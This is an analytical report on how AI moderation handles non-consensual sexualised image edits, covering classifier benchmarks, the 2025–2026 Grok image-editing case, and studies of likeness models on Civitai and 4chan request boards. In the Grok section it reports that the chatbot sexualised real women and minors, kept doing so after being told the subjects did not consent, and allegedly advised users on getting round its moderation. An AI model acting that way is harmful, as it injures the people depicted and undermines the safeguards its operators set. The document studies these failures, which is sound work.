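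### Written policies compared with labelled examples

A classifier might make up for a poor category list by following better instructions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested how well general-purpose AI models apply the rules of the social network Bluesky. They collected 4,000 posts in four equal sets: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged each post, and a third settled disagreements.

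The models then judged the posts with different kinds of guidance. In one arrangement they received a written policy, which came to about 3,000 words in its fullest form. In the other they received ten labelled posts for each category and ten safe posts. The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) and recall R (the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags):

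F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with the examples, while Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. The examples brought no real gain and multiplied the cost of running Gemini by 2.7 and GPT-5.6 by 32. More detailed written rules improved F1 by up to 25%, largely because they stopped models from flagging too much.

Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the rules, so a few posts could change these scores noticeably. The gap between Gemini and Bluesky's system is still large. Bluesky's system wrongly flagged no posts but caught just 12% of the violations, while Gemini caught 67%, but nearly half the posts it flagged broke no rules.

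The study is less informative about absent third parties, because Bluesky's labels mostly describe content. Software applies six of the nine main labels: porn, sexual, figurative, nudity, graphic media and self-harm. Human moderators apply the other three, for rudeness, intolerance and threats, which come closer to identifying a target. None of the nine concerns consent or privacy. The researchers also gave the models each post without its surrounding conversation, which they say matters particularly for rudeness.

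Judgements about rudeness were harder to settle than some judgements about sex. When one model labelled a post "sexual" and another labelled it "porn", the two human reviewers preferred "sexual" in 89% of cases. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, the reviewers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. Disputes about humiliating pictures may well be just as subjective.

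Specialised safety classifiers did worse than general-purpose models. On random posts, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model from which Meta developed it, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. With its own categories, Llama Guard 4 also flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations, though the researchers considered none of those posts unsafe. Part of the shortfall may arise because Llama Guard 4 was built for chatbot conversations, which differ from Bluesky posts. But the small improvement from supplying a new policy suggests that adding a consent rule wouldn't be enough to make the classifier enforce it reliably.

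Developers report better results for some categories in their own tests. Google reports that ShieldGemma 2 has 88% precision and 90% recall on sexually explicit images, measured on about 500 synthetic examples. Meta's model card gives Llama Guard 4 a recall of 69% on English text but only 41% when the prompt contains a single image, averaged over 13 categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives text scores of 0.950 for sexual content, 0.832 for harassment and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These scores summarise precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. They also depend on how common each category is in the test data, so the lower scores do not prove that harassment is harder to detect.

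Like OpenAI's image tests, these tests count an image as a violation only if the definitions cover it, so ShieldGemma 2 could score perfectly without flagging the swimsuit edit.

### Changing the policy while keeping the picture

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that pairs the same image with different policies. For example, a photograph of a naked patient might be acceptable under a policy for medical education but forbidden under one for families. The test has 2,000 items based on 265 images, and nearly every image is allowed under some policies and blocked under others.

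To produce the correct answers, three AI models first described each image through a list of attributes, such as exposed body parts or a medical setting. A majority vote settled disagreements. Software then applied a fixed rule for each policy. If A(x) stands for the attributes of image x, and f is the rule for policy p, the answer in each category is

z = f_p(A(x))

The main score rewards a classifier only when it handles a change of policy correctly for the same image, so a system that always blocks nudity gets no credit for being right half the time. Averaged over the two parts of the test, the scores out of 100 were:

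| System | Policy-shift score |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 72.1 |

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs of policies that give opposite answers for the same picture. The general model they started from scored only 4.8, so a classifier can evidently learn to follow the policy it is given when training penalizes it for giving the same answer under both policies. Llama Guard 4's score suggests that it mostly ignored the change in policy.

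These results do not carry over directly to consent. Every rule in the test depends on attributes visible in the image, but a consent rule would depend on whether the colleague agreed, which none of the three models could determine from the image.

### Changing who is in the picture

No published test of an image classifier appears to compare pictures that differ only in who is depicted or whether that person consented. Varying consent would not change the score of a classifier that receives only the picture, because its input would be the same.

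The test would be informative for classifiers that also receive text. Researchers could submit one picture to Llama Guard 4 with the message "this is me", then again with "this is a woman from work and she doesn't know". They could also change only the face in the picture.

The closest existing evidence is about groups of people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) cites research by Leu and colleagues (2024), who found that classifiers for explicit content wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men. The decision can therefore depend on who is depicted without tracking harm. A woman who edits her own holiday photograph may be wrongly refused more often than a man who does the same, and any protection the colleague gains is accidental.

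To reduce bias in its moderation model, OpenAI filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group or a random object, such as a black blanket, and trained the model to treat only the sentences about groups as hateful. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier model's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. A classifier can therefore learn to consider the target when the text names one. The method does not address consent, since nobody could consent on behalf of an ethnic group.

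### Audits of nudity detectors

Detectors make many mistakes even with nudity, which is visible in the picture. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025), which studies ways to make image generators forget unwanted content, includes a manual check of the tool Nude Detector. The researchers chose images in which the nudity was easy to recognise. The tool's missed-detection rate was 21% on one set of images and 25% on another, and it also reported nudity that was not there. The share of nude pictures that get through may be lower than these rates, because the tool can miss one exposed body part and still flag the picture for another.

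Developers can reduce false positives by requiring a higher score before they flag a picture, at the risk of missing more nudity. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) set the threshold for NudeNet, a nudity detector, at 0.8 because it produces many false positives at lower thresholds. According to the paper, a low rate of flags can also be misleading, because a generator that produces garbled pictures will trigger few flags.

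Nudity detectors are also unsuited to detecting nudification, because they don't show whether somebody altered the picture. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, the study of 4chan, used separate tools to find explicit images, identify AI-generated ones, detect undressing and recognise celebrities. The researchers had to train the undressing detector themselves. Even together, the four tools could not establish whether the person shown had consented.

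### Classifiers that read a policy

Some newer classifiers take a written policy as input along with the material to be classified, so a company can change its policy without retraining the model. OpenAI released two in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Both reason through the policy before labelling text, and neither accepts images. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model that also accepts images and lets operators add rules at run time.

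OpenAI tested its models by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 32.5% for the general model it came from. This test is demanding because errors on individual policies add up. For example, a model that applied each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time would get all seven right on only 48% of inputs, if its mistakes were independent. OpenAI gives no separate result for policies with a consent condition.

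Suppose a company writes: "Block sexualised pictures of a real person unless that person agreed." The benefit depends on what else the classifier receives.

| Evidence in the input | Filter with fixed content categories | Classifier that applies the consent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only the swimsuit picture | Decides by how explicit it is | Has to guess, or follow a default |
| The user writes that she must not find out | Probably makes the same decision | Can block the edit |
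| The user writes that she agreed | Probably makes the same decision | Can allow the edit, relying on the user's word |

The consent rule therefore helps when the conversation contains evidence about consent, although a user who knows the rule can lie. When there is no evidence, the policy needs a default. If the classifier assumes consent, it allows the colleague's picture. If it assumes refusal, the company has in effect banned sexualised pictures of any real person, and xAI announced roughly this restriction for Grok in January 2026. The written condition is still useful because it forces the company to choose a default openly.

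A classifier may also fail to apply the rule it is given. *LPG* (2026), which proposes a faster kind of policy-reading classifier, observes that models reasoning freely tend to skim the policy and rely on what they learned about safety in training. If that training mostly covered nudity, a swimsuit picture could pass despite clear evidence that the woman in it objects. *LPG* tries to prevent skimming by making the model identify the relevant rules and assess each one.

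OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A company could train one to detect evidence of consent, but it would first have to collect and label conversations with and without such evidence. OpenAI's internal policy-reading model is also slow, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which material to send to it. If a company's smaller classifiers detected only explicit content, the swimsuit edit might never reach the model that could apply a consent rule.

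### Signals that a real person is depicted

A system that cannot verify consent can still look for signs that a real person is involved. NCII laws require a real, identifiable person, and *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes detecting one as an open technical problem. Existing guidance doesn't specify how closely a generated picture must resemble someone, which features count, or whether software should reach the same decision as a human investigator.

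An uploaded photograph is probably the best signal that a request involves a real person. Mai and colleagues point out that when software swaps a face or alters part of a photograph, the result may contain the real person's likeness because it is made from their image. The system already holds the upload, so using this signal requires no new database. However, an upload doesn't show whether the person pictured is the user or someone else, such as a colleague, and some uploads will show people who do not exist.

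A name in the request is also easy to check for. But many people share names, some names belong to fictional characters, and a user who uploads a colleague's portrait has no reason to type her name. Websites can sometimes rely on labels instead. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, has a "person of interest" flag for models that imitate real people. The flag avoids the need for face recognition, but it protects a person only when the models that imitate them carry it.

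Faces are harder to match reliably. Mai and colleagues discuss a study that used a similarity threshold to link generated faces in six synthetic face-recognition datasets to real people in the training data. Human reviewers found no visible face in some matches and disagreed about others. Software and people also judge likeness differently. A tattoo or skin mark might identify someone whose face is hidden, but it is unclear whether such features remain reliable in generated pictures.

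The 4chan researchers used Gemini to recognise celebrities, partly because it supports face recognition, and called the task challenging. There is no settled error rate for matching generated pictures to public figures, and any figure would depend on the threshold and on how many faces the system compares. If the chance of a false match with each stored face is q, and a system compares an upload with n faces, the chance of at least one false match is

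1 − (1 − q)^n

assuming that the errors are independent. With a hypothetical q of 1 in 100,000 and a gallery of 10,000 public figures, about 9.5% of uploads showing nobody in the gallery would still produce a match. A human reviewer could correct some of these errors, at the price of looking at strangers' photographs.

Such a gallery would help a film star but not the colleague, whose face isn't in it. To cover private people, a company would have to collect their faces and compare every upload with them, including family photographs unrelated to nudification. A larger gallery would also produce more false matches. With 100,000 faces and the same q, about 63% of uploads showing nobody in the gallery would still match someone in it. The company would need a far more accurate system, or a stricter threshold that missed more of the people it was meant to protect.

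## The Grok image-editing case, 2025–2026

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress women in ordinary photographs, and the chatbot posted the edited images in public replies. xAI, Grok's developer, already had a usage policy with clauses on privacy, pornographic likenesses and the sexualisation of children. The clauses may not have covered these images, xAI may have failed to apply them, or the company may have chosen weak safeguards because they attracted users. Only the first explanation would be direct evidence against sorting requests by content.

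All the companies involved belong to Elon Musk's group. SpaceX, which also owns X, acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026).

### How the requests spread

People were using Grok this way months before it became a global story. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind NCII, cites a May 2025 article by the news site 404 Media about Grok being used publicly on X to remove women's clothes in images. In August 2025, fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America called for an investigation of Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making images and videos, which an xAI employee had said could "do nudity". The federation wrote in its *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement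 into Grok* (2026) that the feature was part of a standalone app at the time of the first request, which made it somewhat harder to use real photographs.

In December, X built the editing tools into the social network. As Popular AI (2026) explains in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, users could now edit a picture that someone else had posted on X and share the result there. The Independent dates the feature to 29 December. Users could tag the Grok account in a reply and ask it to put a woman in a bikini. Others asked for sexual poses, and some of the pictures showed women in violent and humiliating scenes, according to Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.

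Because Grok replied in public, many of these women could find out what had happened to their photographs, unlike the colleague whose swimsuit picture stays on one phone. But everyone else reading the thread could see the images too.

On 2 January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing. Malaysia and Indonesia soon announced temporary bans on the chatbot, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

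xAI's first response, on 9 January, was to limit image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) noted that the company could in theory identify subscribers more easily because it had their card details. That might deter some abuse, but a paywall depends on who is asking and makes no difference to whose photograph a subscriber may edit.

The second restriction, on 14 January, did depend on who was in the picture. X announced measures against the "editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", and Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that they applied to paying subscribers too. This block covered edits everywhere. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that for pictures of real people that Grok generated from scratch, the company promised to block revealing clothing only where such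 images were illegal. Most laws on intimate images leave out ordinary swimwear, so this promise probably covered few bikini pictures.

The same day, Musk posted his own rule that Grok, with adult content switched on, should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as in R-rated films. This rule takes account of who is depicted, since it would allow a topless picture of an invented woman but prohibit one of the colleague. But it covers nudity, not the bikini pictures that had caused much of the outrage.

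### Estimates of scale

The most widely cited figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had produced, sorted them with the help of AI and scaled up the result. The New York Times (2026) separately analyzed images that Grok had posted, using one AI model to find pictures containing women and another to classify those pictures as sexual or not. Its staff then checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Times' total.

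| Estimate | Period | Images analysed | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | About 3.0 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | The same sample | Sexualised images that appear to show children | About 23,000 |
| The New York Times | Nine days | 525,000 images posted from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million |

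Sampling error in CCDH's figures is small. CCDH classified 12,995 images in its sample as sexualised, which puts the total between about 2.97 and 3.03 million if sampling error is the only source of uncertainty. The figure for children rests on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000. The Times must also have scaled up its results, because its total is larger than the number of images it analysed.

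Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports a third estimate, by Bloomberg, of nearly 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour in early January. CCDH's figure works out to about 11,400 an hour. These two estimates may differ because they covered different hours or because CCDH defined "sexualised" more broadly.

The number of these pictures that wronged somebody is much less certain. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the prompts, or determined whether anyone had consented. Its total may therefore include pictures of invented women and users' pictures of themselves. Dupré's reference to millions of "nonconsensual" images goes further than CCDH's data. The researchers had only the finished pictures, so they had to sort them by content, as a classifier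 with the same limit must.

There is other evidence that many of the pictures showed unwilling people. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* describes users taking tens of thousands of ordinary images and undressing or sexualising the people in them without their knowledge or consent. That is far below 3 million, though the two figures count different things. The share of Grok's sexualised images that were non-consensual remains unknown, so it is not possible to work out how many harmless edits a complete ban would have stopped.

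### xAI's policy before and after

The table compares xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), dated 2 January 2025, with SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated 14 August 2026.

| Subject | January 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of activity the list describes | Illegal | Illegal, harmful or abusive |
| Pornographic depictions of a person's likeness | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Undressing real people, or altering their image into an intimate or sexual context | No clause | Prohibited |
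| Violating privacy or the right of publicity | Prohibited, without examples | Prohibited, with undressing as an example |
| Sexualising or exploiting children | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Consent of the person depicted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The earlier clause on "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" protected people with a recognisable likeness, so it was not purely a content category, but it protected them only from pornography. A plain swimsuit picture of the colleague is not pornographic on any ordinary reading, so the clause gave xAI little basis for stopping it.

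The old privacy clause is harder to interpret. A reviewer could have decided that editing a stranger's photograph to show her in a bikini violated her privacy or her right of publicity. But the policy listed the clause as an example of illegal activity, and read that way, it had the same gaps as the torts. A reviewer who read the policy more broadly might have relied on its general instruction not to harm people, though its examples of harm were things like weapons and destroying property.

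The newer text removes most of this doubt. Replacing office clothes with a bikini plausibly counts as "undressing", and a suggestive pose would create a "sexual context" even if the bikini did not. The list is also no longer limited to illegal acts.

The new clause lists such edits as an example of violating "a person's privacy or their right to publicity", so it doesn't simply ban them all. A woman who edits her own holiday photograph violates neither, so consent may matter even though the clause doesn't mention it. But if a reviewer read the example on its own, her edit would break the rule.

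The ban on undressing is older than the August text. *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, records a version containing the ban on 12 July. ConductAtlas' *User Agreement to AUP Compliance* (2026) lists the policy before August as last updated on 11 May, so the July copy was probably the May text. The company therefore added the clause between January 2025 and 12 July 2026, most likely by 11 May. These records do not establish that the clause came after the January outcry, though the outcry is the obvious explanation for it. The August text uses a company name that dates from October, so someone seems to have edited the page without changing the date at the top.

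### Tests after the January block

State attorneys general who wrote to xAI later in January acknowledged that its restrictions appeared to have reduced the volume of sexualised images.

X's restrictions did not stop the sexualised edits altogether. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates products for families, tested Grok on 15 January and found that revealing deepfakes were still relatively easy to obtain with a free account. Peters, in The Verge's *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*, found the same for edits that put real people in sexualised poses. A week later, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the standalone Grok app was still undressing people in photographs. NBC News also found that Grok kept making sexual deepfakes after X had limited some of them, according to Longterm Wiki's *Elon Musk's X limits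 some sexual deepfakes after backlash*.

Some of these failures may have occurred because the restriction covered one product and not another. The 14 January announcement described the block on edits as applying to the Grok account on X, which would not protect people when somebody edits their photographs in a separate app.

Reuters reported in February that Grok continued to generate sexualised images of people even when users warned it that those people did not consent. Reuters obtained sexualised images from 45 of 55 prompts in a first batch and 29 of 43 in a second. A picture alone cannot show whether its subject consents, but the warnings provided that information, so a lack of it cannot explain the failures that followed them. Either the safeguards did not use the warnings or they gave them too little weight.

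Reuters' failure rates of 82% and 67% apply to the prompts it chose, not to everyday use of Grok. Tests like these look only for harmful edits that get through, so they do not show how many women the block prevented from editing pictures of themselves. The results would be more informative alongside matched requests in which the person had agreed to the edit.

Complaints about Grok continued through the autumn. Virginia, which sued in November, alleges that its investigators found the image moderation inconsistent shortly before the suit, and that the chatbot's replies included advice on getting round it. The company says it keeps testing and adjusting its protections.

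### Regulators and lawsuits

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in mid-January and that the British media regulator Ofcom was also investigating. Bonta sent a cease-and-desist letter within days, according to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*. Several other states announced investigations over the following months, but none sued before Virginia and Oregon.

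The attorneys general who wrote jointly to xAI demanded that it make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual sexual images, remove existing ones and act against the users responsible. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice, they also wanted X users to control whether Grok could edit their content. Software could apply this simple consent condition without identifying anyone, but it would give the choice to whoever posted the photograph. If someone posted a group picture from an office party, that person's setting would determine whether Grok could edit their colleagues' faces. The setting also would not stop a user who saved the picture and uploaded it again.

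Private lawsuits began the same month. A class action filed in California on 23 January alleged that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from demand for humiliating images (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, 2026). Three teenagers in Tennessee also sued, alleging that abusers had used school yearbook and homecoming photographs of one of them. In the Netherlands, the organisation Offlimits (2026) issued a writ against xAI in February. Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection ordinance, accusing xAI of promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant (Insurance Journal, 2026). By late November, SpaceX faced more than a dozen lawsuits from individuals.

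In one of the lawsuits, Jess Asato, a member of the UK Parliament, is suing over sexualised images of her. The company's defence is that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy. Citron would presumably reply that the wrong is imposing a sexual identity on someone, whether or not anybody is deceived. The defence is also in tension with the company's own policy, which lists undressing real people as an example of violating privacy or publicity rights, though the two don't strictly contradict each other because a company may prohibit more than the law does. If the court accepts the defence, privacy law would offer little protection to people whose edited pictures appear under the name of a well-known chatbot.

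The company has meanwhile sued users. In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). By November, SpaceX was suing at least two people in the United States. Such suits may deter others, but they come after the images exist and treat the user as the main wrongdoer.

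### The Virginia and Oregon complaints

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated consumer protection lawsuits on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented which safeguards Grok had and how well they enforced them, and that they deliberately concealed risks. Oregon makes similar claims and adds that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice. The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon.

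These claims depend on what the companies promised and what they delivered, so they largely avoid the question of whether a bikini picture meets a legal definition of an intimate image. They can also protect some absent third parties. Popular AI explains that the promises shaped what people could expect when they posted photographs on X, as well as when they used Grok. If a stranger edits a woman's holiday picture, she has no part in the request but may still be a misled customer of X. The colleague would have a weaker connection to X if she had never joined it and the user took her portrait from the staff page.

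Both states allege a motive. Virginia claims that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to promote a lagging product, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Virginia also cites the companies' promotion of Grok's "rebellious streak". According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026), Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate testing before release, adequate filtering of prompts and outputs, independent evaluation, and effective monitoring of how users got past restrictions.

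The company denies that it tolerated the abuse. In a statement on the day of the filings, X's safety team blamed people who deliberately violated the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said the company had promptly tightened its protections and that it uses classifiers to check every prompt and output, suspends accounts, and notifies the police.

In that statement, the company condemns "explicit images of real people made without their consent" and describes protections designed to refuse "explicit" images of minors or real people. An ordinary bikini picture isn't explicit, so classifiers could screen every prompt and output, as the company describes, and still allow the swimsuit edit. The statement therefore addresses the allegations about pornography and child abuse more directly than those about bikinis.

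The courts have not yet ruled on either state's allegations.

### Weighing the explanations

A gap in the policy's definition would explain the bikini pictures of adults well. Salon reported in January that Grok would not show people naked but did put women in very little clothing. One would expect this from a system that blocked only nudity, and the policy's ban on pornography covered roughly the same content. The Record, however, reports that users could create realistic nude images from a single photograph. On most readings, the old ban on pornographic likenesses would cover those images, so they need a different explanation.

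The images of children are the clearest enforcement failure. xAI's policy prohibited sexualising children throughout the period, and no question of consent arises, so better definitions would not have prevented these images. Bloomberg Law described the images reported on 2 January as an apparent violation of that policy, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General concluded that some of Grok's images of children broke the app's terms. According to Oregon, nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that CCDH identified were still publicly accessible on X a week or more later.

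Oregon also cites the company's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects tips about child abuse online. xAI has submitted more than 135,000 reports since 2025, but fewer than 13,500 were initially usable because the rest lacked information that investigators needed. Reports from xAI and X Corp. together rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The rise does not necessarily mean that abuse increased, since a company that starts detecting more abuse will also report more. The missing information is stronger evidence against the company, because it suggests that the company did not follow through even when it had detected something.

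Images of children, though, made up fewer than 1 in 100 of the sexualised images in CCDH's sample. They are central to the lawsuits because they are so serious, but a failure to enforce the child-safety clause cannot explain most of the sexualised images Grok produced. If the old privacy clause covered images of adults in bikinis, xAI failed to enforce its policy on a very large scale, but if the clause covered only what the law already prohibited, the policy had a gap. The narrower reading seems somewhat more natural because the policy listed the clause under illegal activities.

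A commercial decision would explain why xAI left either problem in place. A company that wanted a permissive product could write a narrow clause, spend little on enforcing it and put the editor beside every photograph on a social network. The public evidence is suggestive. News reports and advocacy groups had warned of the danger months before, and Dupré reports that Musk praised X's user growth during the surge. The company announced a block on edits within about 16 days of the feature's launch, so it could probably have built one earlier.

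The evidence does not prove intent. Marketing nudity of invented adults is a different decision from permitting pictures of unwilling women, and Musk drew that distinction in a post, though only after the outcry. The flaws in the January block also suggest that such edits were difficult to stop reliably. Internal documents could settle much of this. Virginia's account would be far more convincing if they showed that xAI's staff had proposed a block on editing real people before December and that managers had rejected it to gain users. If they showed instead that nobody had considered bikinis because everyone was thinking about nudity, the categories would deserve more of the blame.

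### How far the Grok case generalises

The Grok case shows that a rule covering only pornographic content can miss a common and serious harm in a product that millions of people use, but not how often this happens elsewhere. Grok was unusual in that it was advertised as permissive, drew on a social network full of other people's photographs, and published its edits. CCDH could sample Grok's output because so much of it was public. An image editor that delivered the same pictures privately might fail just as often, but no one would be able to count the failures.

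The decline after January also has several possible causes. The limits on editing images of real people may have caused it, which would support the argument that rules should depend on who is depicted. But xAI had introduced the paywall five days earlier, governments were threatening action, and users may have grown more cautious or lost interest. Separating these causes would require data from comparable services that changed only one thing, or xAI's own logs of what people asked for and what Grok refused.

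The new rule still depends on what the picture shows. The January block covered revealing clothing, so a fully clothed picture of the colleague kissing her manager could pass, although she consented to neither that picture nor the bikini one. The Grok reports concern sexualised pictures almost exclusively, so they offer little evidence about how content categories apply to a forged email, a stalker's table of gym visits or a false claim of theft.

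## Studies of hosting sites, reporting systems and appeals

Several services had consent rules before Grok began editing photographs on X, and researchers have measured how well some of those rules worked. They studied sites where people share image-generating models, forums where people request fake nudes, and social networks that decide whether to remove reported pictures.

### Downloadable models of real people

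Anyone can download an open image-generating model and train it to generate images of a particular person. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), produces a small add-on file and leaves the original model unchanged. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, report that making this file can take as little as 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. If the creator publishes the file, anyone who downloads it can make unlimited pictures of that person.

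The researchers first collected every model on Civitai that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which had been downloaded about 14.9 million times since the site launched in November 2022. An initial check suggested that almost all were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, although a count based on creators' tags will include some mistakes. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. Not everyone depicted in the tagged models was famous, since one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

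They then examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open models, on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads. From the names and descriptions, they labelled by hand just over 2,000 as meant to depict identifiable people. Of these, 96% depicted women, and nothing suggested that any of the people depicted had consented to this.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai, before May 2025 |
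|---|---|---|
| Sexual content showing real people | Prohibited without their explicit consent | Prohibited in any "mature or suggestive context" |
| Publishing a model of a real person without consent | Prohibited | Not clearly prohibited |
| Models of identifiable people in the sample | 197 of 5,158 (3.8%) | 1,884 of 10,191 (18.5%) |

Hugging Face's rule covered these models, so the 197 hosted on the site were enforcement failures. Civitai's policy had a definitional gap, because it restricted the pictures on display, such as the samples that advertise a model, but barely addressed what the model could produce once downloaded. A creator could train a model on sexual images of an actress and stay within the rules by advertising it with pictures of her fully dressed. According to one description, the model seemed more likely than others to produce revealing clothing.

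Civitai's share is almost five times Hugging Face's, but the stricter wording may not be the reason. Civitai specialises in image generation, while Hugging Face hosts models of every kind, and the researchers had to use different download thresholds for the two sites. For ethical reasons they generated no pictures, so they could not establish how many of the models produce sexual images. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude", perhaps because openly sexual labels make removal more likely.

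Civitai could have acted against these models sooner. Its "person of interest" flag already marked models of real people, which made up about 15% of the add-on files on the site, according to Wagner and Cetinic. It also enforced some rules well. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic pictures of children, which Civitai banned, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery.

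### Civitai's ban and its effects

In May 2025 Civitai removed models that reproduce the likeness of real people. This closed the gap left by judging models on their sample pictures, because the new rule depended on whether the person was real.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about what happened next. It analysed 282,154 comments from a recurring thread about fake intimate images on 4chan's general "/b/" board. Mentions of models, add-on files and similar resources rose briefly in July and August 2025. One user complained that since the ban, people had to make new celebrity models privately, and that models of two particular women were now hard to find.

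The researchers suggest that the ban may have pushed some of the sharing onto 4chan. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they cannot compare the summer rise with the level before it. The number of mentions is also a poor measure of how many pictures people made.

Removed models often remain available elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* examined 1,451 sexual models that users had shared on another 4chan board and found nearly all of them on a single archive site. Almost all the models on that site had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original host had deleted 63% of them at least once, yet people could still download them. The ban still has some use, because an obscure archive probably reaches fewer people than a popular site with a search box. But the findings suggest that stopping a model before publication protects people better than deleting it afterwards.

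The ban would protect the colleague less. Training a LoRA takes a set of photographs, which are easy to find for a film star, but newer tools can make a fake nude or a video of someone from a single picture, so nobody would have to publish a model of the colleague.

### Whether private people have become the main targets

*From Celebrities to Anyone* collected 80,366 posts from 4chan's Adult Requests board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. People there post a photograph, usually an ordinary one, and ask others to undress the person in it. The study's software identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos, and 55.8% of them depicted people who were not celebrities. Private people were also the targets of 74.75% of the 16,876 requests.

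The paper contrasts its 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research and describes the difference as a significant shift. The comparison is weak because the earlier research looked at sites such as MrDeepFakes, which accepted only celebrity targets. Researchers would need older figures from the same board to show a change over time, and this study covers only 41 days.

The software that recognised celebrities was right on 88 of 100 test images. If every error were a celebrity mistaken for a private person, the private share of the images and videos would fall to about 44%, but the share of requests would stay near 63%. The software could not determine whether a requester knew the target. Some threads show this, because the people who fulfil requests ask for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, or accept only targets the requester knows in real life.

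Medeiros and colleagues found the opposite pattern on "/b/", where 6,098 posts requested content about celebrities and only 190 about private people. That thread centred on sharing celebrity models, so the two boards probably attract different users. Together, the studies show that private people are common targets where anyone can ask for an edit, but they don't show that private people have replaced celebrities overall.

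Even without a shift, companies that relied on lists of famous faces and searches for news reports to detect a lack of consent would miss most of the people in the Adult Requests threads, whose pictures rarely appeared outside the thread where someone had requested them.

### The same kind of picture reported in two ways

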